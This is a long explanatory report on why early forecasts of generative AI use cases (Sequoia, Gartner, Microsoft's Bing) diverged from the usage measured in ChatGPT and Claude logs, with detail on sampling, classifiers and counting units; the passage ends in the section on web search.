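# Why early forecasts of generative AI use cases diverged from actual usage

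## What was forecast in 2022 and 2023, and how use is measured

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web. In the months around that release, investors, management consultants, economists, AI companies and researchers who study misuse published predictions about how people would mainly use the technology. Between them, they expected it to write marketing copy, displace search engines, take over much office work, do students' homework and fill the internet with propaganda.

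Since late 2024, AI companies have published statistics on millions of real conversations, and economists have surveyed who uses the systems and for what. Some of the forecasts have held up against this evidence. Others look wrong at first, but not once one checks what the forecasters claimed or what the statistics count. This comparison matters because many of the harms that people fear from AI depend on who uses a system, how, and how widely, so anticipating those harms requires forecasting use.

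### From the GPT-3 API to agents

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access usually charge by the token. With further training to follow instructions, the same program can answer questions, rewrite letters or produce working code. People use these models through products, which shape what people do with them.

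OpenAI's first commercial product of this kind was an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It opened in June 2020 with GPT-3. Developers could build apps on it, and the apps' users might never learn whose model wrote the replies. One such developer was Replika, which offered chatbot friends, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

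OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 as a "research preview", a label for something a company wants to learn from before selling it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call it a "slapdash demonstration" and describe a company unprepared to sell a consumer product to millions. Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and later ran ChatGPT, told them that the company began to track hourly, daily and monthly use only in early 2023, through an outside contractor, and that the step was controversial. Researchers there judged a demonstration by whether it impressed people, and Turley recalled their reaction as "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not". When many of the forecasts appeared, OpenAI had barely begun to count its users and had done even less to study what they typed.

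Growth was very fast. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users above one billion by August 2026.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents came into wide use in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in mid-2026 that most Claude usage had taken the form of conversation a year earlier, and that sessions now increasingly consisted of long tasks in its agent products, Claude Code and Cowork. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew fivefold between January and June 2026, according to the Harvard economist David Deming, a co-author of the 2025 ChatGPT study. By then agents accounted for most of the output tokens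 among OpenAI's business customers. The forecasts of 2022 and 2023 were therefore made soon after one change in the technology's main product and not long before another.

### Who was forecasting, and what for

Investors wanted to know which companies to fund. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published the best-known forecast for investors in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and organized it by the kinds of product a start-up might sell. Consultancies write for executives who set budgets, so they estimated how much money generative AI could be worth to each department. McKinsey's June 2023 report put the total at trillions of dollars a year. Economists wanted to know which jobs the technology would affect, so they scored occupations for exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a language model could in principle speed up substantially.

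AI companies had several reasons to forecast uses. They had to choose what to build, persuade investors that a market existed, and write rules against harmful uses, and OpenAI's policy staff were already arguing about companion apps in 2020. Security researchers who studied misuse mainly wanted to give a warning in time. Someone who estimates how cheaply a propaganda office could write fake posts hopes that platforms and governments will act before the posts appear. If they do act and the flood of posts never comes, the forecast was not simply wrong, so this kind of forecast is unusually hard to grade.

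These purposes shaped which uses the forecasts covered. Investors had little reason to write about uses nobody would pay for, and labour economists had little reason to write about uses outside paid work. Neither group had much reason to write about someone at home asking a free chatbot how to clean a hardwood floor.

A good deal of confusion also comes from treating statements of potential as predictions. A prediction is a claim that something will happen by some date, and later evidence can contradict it. A statement of potential is a claim only about what a system could do if people adopted it, the price were right and nothing else stood in the way. For example, a measured share of two percent would refute "By 2025, AI will write a third of all customer emails", but not "AI could write a third of all customer emails". Exposure scores are statements of potential, and so are consultancies'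 estimates of the value AI "could" create. Readers and headline writers often turned "could" into "will", and some authors did little to prevent it.

Statements of potential can still be challenged. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether the system can do the task, and they can track whether the gap between what is possible and how people use the system has closed over time. A later measure, observed exposure, is meant to track that gap. It is the share of a job's tasks for which such use appears in usage logs, with automated use weighted more heavily. But a low usage share alone cannot show that a statement of potential was false.

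### Five aspects of a forecast

Predictions can also be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to look at each part separately. Suppose somebody wrote in 2022, "Within two years, millions of home cooks will get their recipes from a chat app, and cookbook sales will collapse." This prediction makes a claim about each of five aspects.

The purpose is what people want done, here finding a recipe. The product is what they use to do it, here a chat app rather than, say, a feature on a supermarket's website. The users are the people who adopt it, here home cooks rather than restaurant chefs. Scale and timing are how much use there is and when it arrives, here millions within two years. The consequences are what follows for everyone else, here what happens to cookbook publishers.

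If millions of people do ask chatbots for recipes but cookbook sales hold steady, perhaps because people buy cookbooks as presents, then the forecast was right about demand and wrong about its effect. Calling the whole forecast right or wrong would lose most of that information. Forecasters in 2022 and 2023 often left some of the five aspects blank. Those blanks are worth recording, because a forecast with no date and no named users is hard to prove wrong.

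### How a usage log study works

Checking the purpose and scale of use requires some record of what people do. The main instrument is the usage log study, in which software sorts a provider's real conversations into categories and the provider publishes only totals. For a long time, almost no such studies existed. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Anthropic's system, gives several reasons. Users tell chatbots private things, reviewers may come across distressing material, there are too many conversations for people to read, and a company that publishes its usage gives information to its competitors. The forecasters of 2022 and 2023 worked without data that the AI companies could, in principle, have produced.

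For their 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues drew messages at random from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, dating from May 2024 to June 2025. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, gives the number of conversations as 1.5 million. That figure is probably a count of messages, since *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports 1.58 million messages drawn from over 1.1 million conversations.

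How researchers draw a sample matters more than its size. OpenAI continues the measurements in a public series called Signals, which samples 100,000 messages from each month. According to OpenAI's notes on method, Signals picks messages directly, whereas the 2025 paper picked conversations first and then took a message from each. Suppose the records held only two conversations, one with a single question about boiling an egg and the other with 99 messages about a spreadsheet. The egg question would make up half the sample if researchers picked by conversation, but one percent if they picked by message. Real data are less extreme, but this difference in method does make the published shares differ somewhat between the paper and the series.

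Next, OpenAI's GPT-5 labels the messages, using a separate prompt that Chatterji and colleagues wrote for each thing they wanted to know. It labeled nearly a million messages, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI has since published the prompts. One is for judging whether a message seems likely to be part of someone's work. A request to rewrite an HR complaint counts, but a question about whether ice reduces pimples does not. Another is for sorting messages into asking (the user wants information or advice), doing (the user wants the model to produce something) and expressing (neither). A third is for assigning each message one of 24 topics, which the researchers then merge into six broad topics and a category for the rest.

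A single message is often too short to interpret, since "make it shorter" could refer to anything. A whole conversation can cover too many topics, because some people use the same chat for months and switch between subjects such as tax and holidays. The researchers therefore have the model label one message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The model receives no information about the user's job or education.

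The researchers then checked the model against human judgment by having people and the model label the same set of messages. They could not use the private conversations for this, so they used WildChat, a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. Deming points out that there is no true answer to compare the labels with, and that human raters agreed with the model more often than with one another. This is reassuring about the model but raises some doubt about the categories.

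Some categories are shakier than others. A study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with OpenAI's, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), reused OpenAI's categories and reports a kappa of 0.55 for its classifier of intent. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate that chance alone would give. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If asking, doing and expressing occurred in the proportions that OpenAI published for ChatGPT (49%, 40% and 11%), chance alone would produce agreement on about 41 messages in 100, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean agreement on about 74.

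The same study gives a precision of 0.35 for "expressing", so only about a third of the messages with that label were labelled correctly. Such errors can badly distort the estimate of a rare use. In another invented example, 2% of messages are truly expressive, and the classifier catches 80% of those but mislabels 3% of everything else. The measured share is then 1.6% + 2.9% = 4.5%, more than double the true share, and the precision is 35%. Sampling error is much smaller. With 100,000 messages, a share of 5% has a standard error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI's own classifier may do better than the one in the four-country study, but a published share of 1% or 2% still warrants more doubt than a share of 30%.

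Finally, the company reports totals. In Signals, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts to meet a formal standard called differential privacy, which ensures that adding or removing any one message barely changes the published results. The amount of noise depends on how much a single message could shift the tables. Each message weighs at most 1.5 and can appear in at most 21 tables, so its combined effect is at most √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87, which is tiny compared with 100,000. The noise therefore has little effect on the global mix of topics but matters more for smaller groups, such as one topic in one small American state. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the 2025 study also linked usage to people's occupations and education, inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 users.

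### Clio and the Economic Index

OpenAI's method has an obvious weakness as a test of forecasts because its researchers chose the 24 topics beforehand, so a use that nobody had thought of can only fall under "other" or the nearest familiar heading. Clio, Anthropic's system, instead builds its categories from the conversations. A model first notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as the task the user requested, and omits private details. The system converts these descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar descriptions close together, and the standard k-means algorithm groups nearby descriptions into clusters. A model then reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. The system drops clusters that come from too few accounts, and another model pass removes summaries that still contain private information. Finally, the system groups thousands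 of small clusters under a few dozen large ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. That figure is probably an upper bound, because a model wrote the chats and real users' chats are less tidy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. The method is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

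An analysis of a million conversations from individual Claude users found many predictable uses, such as web and mobile app development, which made up more than a tenth of the conversations. It also found clusters for interpreting dreams and running tabletop role-playing games, which would have been unlikely to appear on a list of business applications in 2022.

Anthropic's Economic Index applies the same method to the narrower question of which work tasks people bring to Claude. It matches conversations to entries in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. The first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), covered over four million conversations and found that software development and writing together made up nearly half of use. It also began to separate automated use, in which a person hands a task over, from augmentative use, in which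 the person works on it with the model.

The matching identifies tasks, not users' jobs, so the results can mislead. In November 2025, the second-largest group of tasks on Claude's chat service belonged to education and library occupations. The group's size had little to do with the number of teachers. Anthropic (2026) explains that it consists mostly of help with coursework, along with the preparation of teaching materials. The database is also incomplete. Deming found that its official entry for economics professors lists 22 tasks but not podcasting.

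### The mix, and what falls outside it

Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%) account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance means advice fitted to the person who asks, including tutoring, how-to questions and fitness plans. Writing includes editing and translating the user's own text as well as producing new text. Seeking information is the closest to a web search. Programming and self-expression had small shares, and non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. A year later, OpenAI reported that the same three topics still led, and that images and other media were growing fastest and made up 7.8% of messages.

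Comparing a forecast with usage data requires care with the labels. In the prompts that OpenAI published, a request for a three-paragraph essay on Abraham Lincoln is an example of writing, whatever the reason for it, so schoolwork is spread across several categories. Slides for a tax law conference count as multimedia, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as games and role play. Each choice is defensible, but a forecaster who wrote about "education" or "companionship" in 2023 did not have these boundaries in mind.

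Larger gaps come from what the companies leave out of the sample. Signals, whose data now run to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the series probably underrepresents business and technical uses because it omits enterprise accounts and Codex, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says it also omits education products. OpenAI also excludes deleted chats, people who state an age under 18, and people who have opted out of sharing their messages for training. These omissions make the data especially poorly suited to testing forecasts about office automation, coding or schools.

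The original Clio study likewise left out business and API customers. The Economic Index has since added API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34% of conversations in Claude's chat service and 46% of that API traffic, according to Anthropic. Neither figure measures coding's share of all AI use, because programmers are especially likely to use Claude and each company's log covers only its own product. Deming notes that such records contain little information about non-users or people who switch between models. If someone writes letters with ChatGPT and code with Claude, for example, each company's log includes only one of those uses.

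Measured use also depends on the dates sampled. Until 2026, each edition of the Economic Index drew on a seven-day sample. Anthropic now samples continuously, and has found that the share of personal conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on the day before the American filing deadline as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from around the deadline would have overstated how much people usually use Claude for tax.

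Even with better sampling, the companies would still choose the categories, run the classifiers and decide what to release. *How people use ChatGPT*, a paper on this problem, notes that outside researchers cannot apply a different classifier or test a hypothesis that the operator did not report on. Public collections such as WildChat allow both, but the people in them chose to take part and are not typical. Tamkin and colleagues examined two public collections and found many requests for image-generation prompts in one and many conversations that simply tested the model's limits in the other. The company reports are the best evidence available, but the companies have an interest in how the results look.

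### Messages, conversations and tokens

Even with a perfect log, researchers would have to decide what to count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people each send a chatbot 10 messages. Of these people, 950 ask for recipes, and each of their messages uses 500 tokens, including the reply. The other 50 are programmers who ask the model to work on a large body of code, and each of their messages uses 50,000 tokens. The recipe users open a new chat for every recipe, while each programmer stays in a single chat.

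| What one counts | Recipes | Programming | Programming's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Conversations | 9,500 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Messages | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Tokens | 4.75 million | 25 million | 84% |

The same behavior can make programming look like a negligible, minor or dominant use of generative AI, depending on whether one counts people, messages or tokens. The right count depends on the question. Counting people or messages is better for assessing the risk of bad advice, because it shows how many chances the advice has to do harm. Counting tokens is better for finding out how computing capacity is used, or where revenue comes from at a company that bills by the token. An investor's forecast that coding would be the big market and an economist's finding that coding is a small share of messages can therefore both be true.

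Anthropic reports large differences in token use between tasks. Among work conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Building an app therefore uses more than fifteen times as many tokens as a typical explanation, even without counting Claude Code. Agents have also made message counts a poorer measure of use. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A company that counted messages would see use fall as people handed more work to agents.

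### Surveys and online posts

Surveys fill some of the gaps in the logs. They can reach people who use no AI, people who use four products, and people who use AI through an employer's account that a consumer sample leaves out. This makes them the right way to answer questions about users and timing. A nationally representative US survey that Deming runs with two other economists found that 56% of working-age adults had used generative AI within three years of its arrival on the mass market, compared with 20% for the personal computer and 30% for the internet at the same point.

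People report whether they use AI more reliably than what they use it for. Chatterji and colleagues cite research that gives reason to expect bias in people's reports of their own AI use, and a student or junior lawyer, for example, might understate it. Respondents can also be unrepresentative. Anthropic improved on surveys alone by linking answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their actual usage, but roughly 30% of the respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which employ 4% of American workers. The company also excluded people with fewer than five sessions, so the answers come from more frequent users.

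Counts of online posts are the weakest of the common sources, although they spread fastest in the press. Researchers collect posts about AI use from forums such as Reddit, sort them and rank the themes. People post about what moved, amused or frightened them, and hardly anyone posts about routine uses such as rewording an email. A ranking based on such posts, published by Harvard Business Review in 2025, put therapy and companionship at the top. But in OpenAI's logs, self-expression, which includes conversations about relationships and feelings, is one of the smaller topics. Posts can show that a practice exists and what it means to the people who do it, but they give almost no information about how common it is.

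## Marketing copy and generated images

Sequoia Capital's September 2022 essay *Generative AI*, by Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, is the best-known early forecast of what people would do with the technology. Huang and Grady listed eight kinds of application that excited them, starting with copywriting. The others were writing assistants for particular trades (such as contract law or screenwriting), code generation, art, games, media and advertising, design, and social media. For copywriting, they reasoned that sales, marketing and customer support teams need a lot of short, stylized text tailored to its readers, and have little time or money to produce it.

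Huang and Grady did not call the order of their list a ranking, and a list of exciting applications is closer to a statement of potential than to a prediction. They used the word "predictions" only for a passage about what a successful product would look like. They wrote that start-ups would build apps on top of large general models such as GPT-3. Each app would gather data from its users and use it to fine-tune a model, training it further on one kind of task so that it did that task better or more cheaply. They called the result a "little brain" on top of the general model's "big brain". Most apps at the time were plugins for existing software, such as Photoshop or a code editor, and Huang and Grady thought this was a good way for a start-up to find its first users.

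They also explained why such a company would be hard to dislodge. Heavy use would produce data that improved the model, and the better model would attract more users. The best companies would therefore probably pick a specific field, such as code, design or gaming, "rather than trying to be everything to everyone". ChatGPT, however, was a single chat window for almost any request.

Other investors held similar views. In *AI in 2023*, an issue of the newsletter *Digital Native*, Rex Woodbury of the venture capital firm Index Ventures divided the uses of generative AI into creativity and productivity. His first examples of productivity were tools for writers and marketers, including the copywriting apps Jasper and Copy.ai, and he suspected that many of the best AI start-ups would sell software by subscription. He also expected people to prefer generated images to generated text, and later video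 to images, just as Instagram had always been more popular than Twitter and TikTok was now taking users from Instagram. Later in 2023, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI Is Exploding. These Are The Most Important Trends To Know* described writing apps as a fast-growing category. The firm expected application companies to capture more of the value that was then going to suppliers of models and cloud services.

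### What the early evidence looked like

Some figures on use existed before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do what users asked. The team used prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and had contractors sort them by use.

| Type of request | Share of prompts |
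|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Answering open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarizing | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Answering questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

In this table, requests to generate text outnumbered requests to rewrite it by about seven to one, so a reader in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that people wanted a machine that writes from scratch.

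The sample was a poor guide to the market, though, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted varied training examples rather than a representative sample. They left out customers whose own apps were running on the API, which excluded anything Jasper's users typed into Jasper. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and kept at most 200 prompts from any one user. Both steps reduce the number of repetitive, template-based requests of the kind a copywriting app sends. The "generation" category also covered far more than copy, and one illustrative prompt was for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Many people who visit a page for trying out a text generator will also ask it to write something, whatever they might use it for later.

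Investors could also look at revenue. According to Contrary Research, Jasper's founders had run Proof, a start-up whose widgets displayed live customer activity on websites. Proof's growth stalled in October 2020, and the founders laid off half the team and began experimenting with GPT-3. In January 2021 they launched Jasper, then called Conversion.ai, with templates for Facebook and Google ads. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, reached $42.5 million for 2021.

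Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, counted 70,000 Jasper customers. Many were small businesses that used it in place of expensive content agencies. Others were freelancers who improved their writing with it and resold the result on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. In 2022 investors put $125 million into Jasper at a valuation of $1.5 billion, about twenty times the revenue that Sacra expected for that year. Forecasters could therefore see a model that wrote passable short text, a trade that needed a lot of it, and customers who were already paying. The models' weaknesses also mattered less in copywriting, because a marketer reads a draft before publishing and can easily discard a bad one.

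### Jasper after ChatGPT

Jasper's text came from OpenAI's model, and by the start of 2023 Jasper charged at least $29 a month per user. But OpenAI also offered the public a free chatbot that could write ads, among other things. Woodbury noted in his newsletter that the chatbot's release had surprised Jasper, which worried about losing business to its supplier.

Jasper cut staff nine months after raising $125 million. *Jasper AI Laying Off Staff 9 Months After $125M Raise* quotes chief executive Dave Rogenmoser hinting that the company would focus on serving the marketing industry. Rogenmoser stepped down in 2023, and Jasper cut its internal valuation by 20%, according to the industry newsletter NeuronFeed, which also reports another round of layoffs in May 2025.

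Jasper stayed in business after ChatGPT's release. Latka, a database of software companies' revenue, lists Jasper's revenue as $75 million for January 2022, $120 million for November 2023 and $88 million for June 2025. The dates are imprecise, since Latka also lists $45 million for January 2021, the month Jasper launched. If the figures are roughly right, Jasper grew for about a year alongside ChatGPT and then lost about a quarter of its revenue. Meanwhile, it turned toward larger customers. Built In Boston counts more than 850 of them and puts the company's valuation at about $1.3 billion in early 2024.

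Estimated revenue at Jasper, the best-known specialist, fell even as more marketers adopted AI, so a lack of interest among marketers does not explain the decline. TechIntelPro's *Jasper 2026 AI in Marketing Report* (2026) summarizes Jasper's own survey of 1,400 marketers, in which 91% used AI, up from 63% in 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because a company that sells AI to marketers is likely to reach the keener ones, but that bias would affect both years, and the rise is large. NeuronFeed's explanation is that a company cannot charge for the quality of its text alone when general chatbots write just as well. Copy.ai, the other start-up that investors liked to name, moved from copywriting to software agents for sales teams.

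In Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two*, published a year after their first essay, Huang and Grady listed what they had got wrong. They had expected model companies and application companies to separate, but the most successful products came from companies that did both. They conceded that copywriting and image generation were already overcrowded in 2022. They also no longer trusted that start-ups could gain a lasting advantage by using data from their users to improve their models, because the next general model might erase that advantage. They now thought customers' working habits and networks of users offered better protection.

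Investors also had data on how often people came back, which they measure by dividing an app's daily users by its monthly users. The best consumer companies score 60–65% and WhatsApp scores 85%, but the median generative AI app scored 14%, meaning its monthly users opened it on about four days out of thirty on average. An app that only writes ads gives a small business few reasons to open it every day, while one that also answers questions about tax or cooking gives it more.

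A specialist can still do well if it has something a chatbot lacks. NeuronFeed cites Hightouch, a marketing company that added $70 million in annual recurring revenue in the 20 months after it launched an AI product. Its software works with a company's existing customer records, so it can select a message's recipients as well as write it. This is closer to Sequoia's revised view than to the "little brain".

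### What people ask chatbots to write

Writing did become one of the largest uses of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study, found that it made up 28.1% of all messages. It also made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, according to a passage quoted in National Review. Most of this writing differs from what investors had in mind. Requests to edit or critique text the user supplied made up 10.6% of all messages and translation another 4.5%, together more than half of the writing category. Requests to draft a personal message or similar text made up 8%. Chatterji and colleagues count about two-thirds of writing messages as requests to alter the user's own text.

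The categories do not exactly match those of Ouyang and colleagues, but the shift from seven-to-one in favor of new text to two-to-one against it is too large for that mismatch to explain. The chat window probably caused much of the shift. People can paste in a clumsy email and ask for a better one, and far more people have a use for that than have a reason to open an API account.

Claude's logs give some support for this. Anthropic uses a classifier to estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand a user's prompt and Claude's reply. Replies are on average about one year harder than prompts, but the gap is close to zero for blog posts, academic papers and emails. Anthropic tentatively attributes the smaller gap to prompts that already contain draft language or source material in the style of the finished piece.

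In the same mid-2026 data, a classifier sorted conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products into more than 30 kinds of output. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Among work conversations, the most common were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%) and analyses and summaries (6%). Marketing content was not among these, so it probably did not exceed 6% of work conversations.

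Work accounts for 80% of the conversations that produce marketing content and 81% of those that produce blog posts or articles, and requests for marketing copy drop at weekends. By contrast, more than 80% of creative writing is personal, mainly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. The 13% that people do for work is mostly scripts for short videos, screenwriting and speeches, so hobbyists greatly outnumber the screenwriters in Sequoia's forecast.

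Counting conversations rather than tokens may understate marketing's share of use, because conversations that match marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those that match editors' tasks. Even by tokens, marketing would still be one activity among many. The data released with OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) cover 165 work activities, one of which is developing marketing content.

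### Why writing's share fell

Writing has since lost its lead on ChatGPT. Its share of use fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, according to the 2025 study, as quoted in Social Media Today. In OpenAI's Signals series, which uses a different sample, writing fell from 34% in July 2024 to 21% by autumn 2026, when practical advice led with 28.1% (Rijo 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Looking things up now has about as large a share as writing (Southern 2026, *ChatGPT Data*).

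People wrote more with ChatGPT even as writing's share of messages fell. Between June 2024 and July 2025, non-work messages grew about eightfold and work messages more than threefold, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Non-work messages were 53% of the total at the start, so the total grew by a factor of at least 0.53 × 8 + 0.47 × 3 ≈ 5.7. Writing's share fell by a third, so the number of writing messages nearly quadrupled.

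Part of the fall comes from who was using ChatGPT and for what. People write more at work than outside it, and over the same period work shrank from 47% to about 27% of messages. If writing was 40% of work messages and 24% of all messages in mid-2025, it was about 18% of the rest:

(24 − 0.27 × 40) / 0.73 ≈ 18

Moving 20 points of activity from a category where writing makes up 40% to one where it makes up 18% lowers writing's overall share by about 4.4 points, a little over a third of the 12-point fall. The cause of the rest is harder to establish. Some office writing may have moved to employers' accounts or to AI features in email and word processors, neither of which the sample covers. People may also have found more things to ask about. The shift away from work has continued, and Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* reports that work's share of consumer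 requests had fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% by the latest Signals data.

The figure also depends heavily on whose conversations researchers sample. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of Australian chats in the public WildChat collection, writing was the largest topic at 33.2%, while practical guidance made up 14.7%, about half its share in OpenAI's global data. Writing ranks near the top in all of these samples.

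### Images

In 2022, generated images looked more promising than generated text. Sequoia remarked that images had gone viral because people enjoyed sharing them more than text. Midjourney, an image generator that people used through the chat service Discord, had 7.4 million members there by the start of 2023, and by that autumn it had reportedly earned hundreds of millions of dollars with a team of eleven. Lensa, an app that turned selfies into stylized portraits, reportedly made $40–50 million in a few weeks around December 2022. Its customers were buying pictures of themselves, a use that fits poorly into the categories of art, advertising and design.

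Multimedia rose from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages in the year that the 2025 study covers, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI added new image generation, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and multimedia reached 7.8% of messages in the second quarter, including more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Use jumped after both releases, so forecasting demand for images partly meant forecasting when OpenAI would improve its image tools.

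ChatGPT usage has not matched Woodbury's ranking of images above text. Multimedia requests are still less common than practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, even though the category includes analyzing and retrieving media as well as making images. But ChatGPT message counts are a weak test of his claim, because they leave out Midjourney, Photoshop and every other image tool, and one request for a picture may matter more to the user than ten questions. The counts also don't show whether people are making advertisements or birthday cards.

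Forecasters imagined a user who types a short description and receives a finished work, which fits images better than text. Anthropic found that the gap in reading level between Claude's output and the user's prompt is widest for images and graphics, where the output is 2.6 years above the prompt. Anthropic notes that some of this gap may only reflect terse prompts and polished replies, but it is also consistent with people describing a picture in a few words and leaving the rest to the model. With text, people more often start with something already written.

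### How much of the forecast survives

Sequoia was only partly right about writing, and it was wrong about the product and the customer. Huang and Grady described companies using generated text to sell to many strangers. In the logs, people mostly use it to get their own words right, in an email, a report or another language. Someone who had relied on the forecast would have built a tool full of advertising templates, when most users wanted an editor.

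The customers turned out to be different from those Sequoia had in mind, which were marketing teams and, more broadly, knowledge and creative workers. In the 2025 study, writing accounted for 52% of the work messages sent by people in management and business occupations, a far larger group than copywriters. About two-thirds of consumer requests are now unrelated to work. Part of the error came from treating the first paying customers as typical of later ones.

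The verdict on the product needs some qualification because ChatGPT's logs miss whatever people write or draw with AI inside other programs. Sequoia correctly expected AI to arrive inside existing software, but the companies that owned that software often built the AI features themselves. By the time "Act Two" came out, Google had launched its Duet assistant and Adobe its Firefly image generator, and Huang and Grady admitted that they had not foreseen how quickly such companies would respond.

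The prediction that small, fine-tuned apps would beat general ones failed most clearly, probably because Huang and Grady misjudged how soon models would improve. They had expected models to take nearly a decade to write code like an intern or speak without sounding mechanical. With that much time, a start-up could have used its customers' data to stay ahead of general models. A year later they wrote that these abilities had come far sooner, and each new general model reduced the lead of specialists like Jasper. Their first essay gives no figures for how much people would use AI for writing, or by when, so its accuracy on that point can't be judged. Its estimate that generative AI could make billions of workers at least 10% more efficient is a claim about potential, not a forecast of usage.

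Forecasts predicted that the industry would produce durable specialist companies with a chance to become "massive". Midjourney is the best example, but it makes its own model, an arrangement that Sequoia had expected to give way to specialization. Chatbot usage logs are almost no help in judging the effect on professional copywriters, because they contain only the requests that people make to the chatbot, not the jobs that they no longer give to someone else. Sacra's description of small businesses using Jasper in place of agencies suggests that some writers were losing commissions before most people had heard of the technology.

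## Web search

Search was an established market, and Google had handled about nine in ten of the world's searches since at least 2010. In early 2023, many people in the industry expected chatbots to replace search engines and redistribute market share. ChatGPT answered questions directly, while Google returned a list of pages.

### Microsoft's launch of the new Bing

On February 7, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT did and could draw on current web pages. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that "a race starts today", and Michigan Public (2023) reported that executives hoped Bing would eventually overtake Google. According to Bass (2023), Microsoft wanted to gain ground by being first to offer conversational answers.

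Executives explained the financial case to investors the same day, in Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for the search business, said that companies had spent over half a trillion dollars on digital advertising in 2022, about 40% of it on search. Each percentage point of the search market was therefore worth about $2 billion. Ockenden expected Bing to attract new users and existing users to search more. He also expected advertisers to pay more per ad, even if users saw fewer ads, because a conversation reveals more about what someone is trying to do. He said the gains would come gradually, starting on Windows PCs, and named no target share or date.

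Keith Weiss, a Morgan Stanley analyst on the call, worried about cost. AI answers cost a couple of cents each and people made ten billion searches a day, so answering every search with AI would cost about $200 million a day. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that Microsoft had a very small share of the market, so new users would add to profit even at that cost. The cost looked worse for Google, which would be paying to answer searches that already earned it money.

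The day before Microsoft's event, Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, in response to ChatGPT. It first offered Bard separately from its search engine and later added AI answers to search.

### Gartner's 25%

A year later the research company Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026, as marketers lost search traffic to chatbots and other "virtual agents". Alan Antin, the analyst behind the prediction, said that generative AI products were becoming substitute answer engines and replacing queries that people would otherwise have typed into search engines.

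At the time, TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* called the prediction aggressive, since Bing had gained little share in 2023 despite the publicity. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024) reported an informal poll that week of people who optimize websites for search engines, in which only a fifth thought volume would stay the same.

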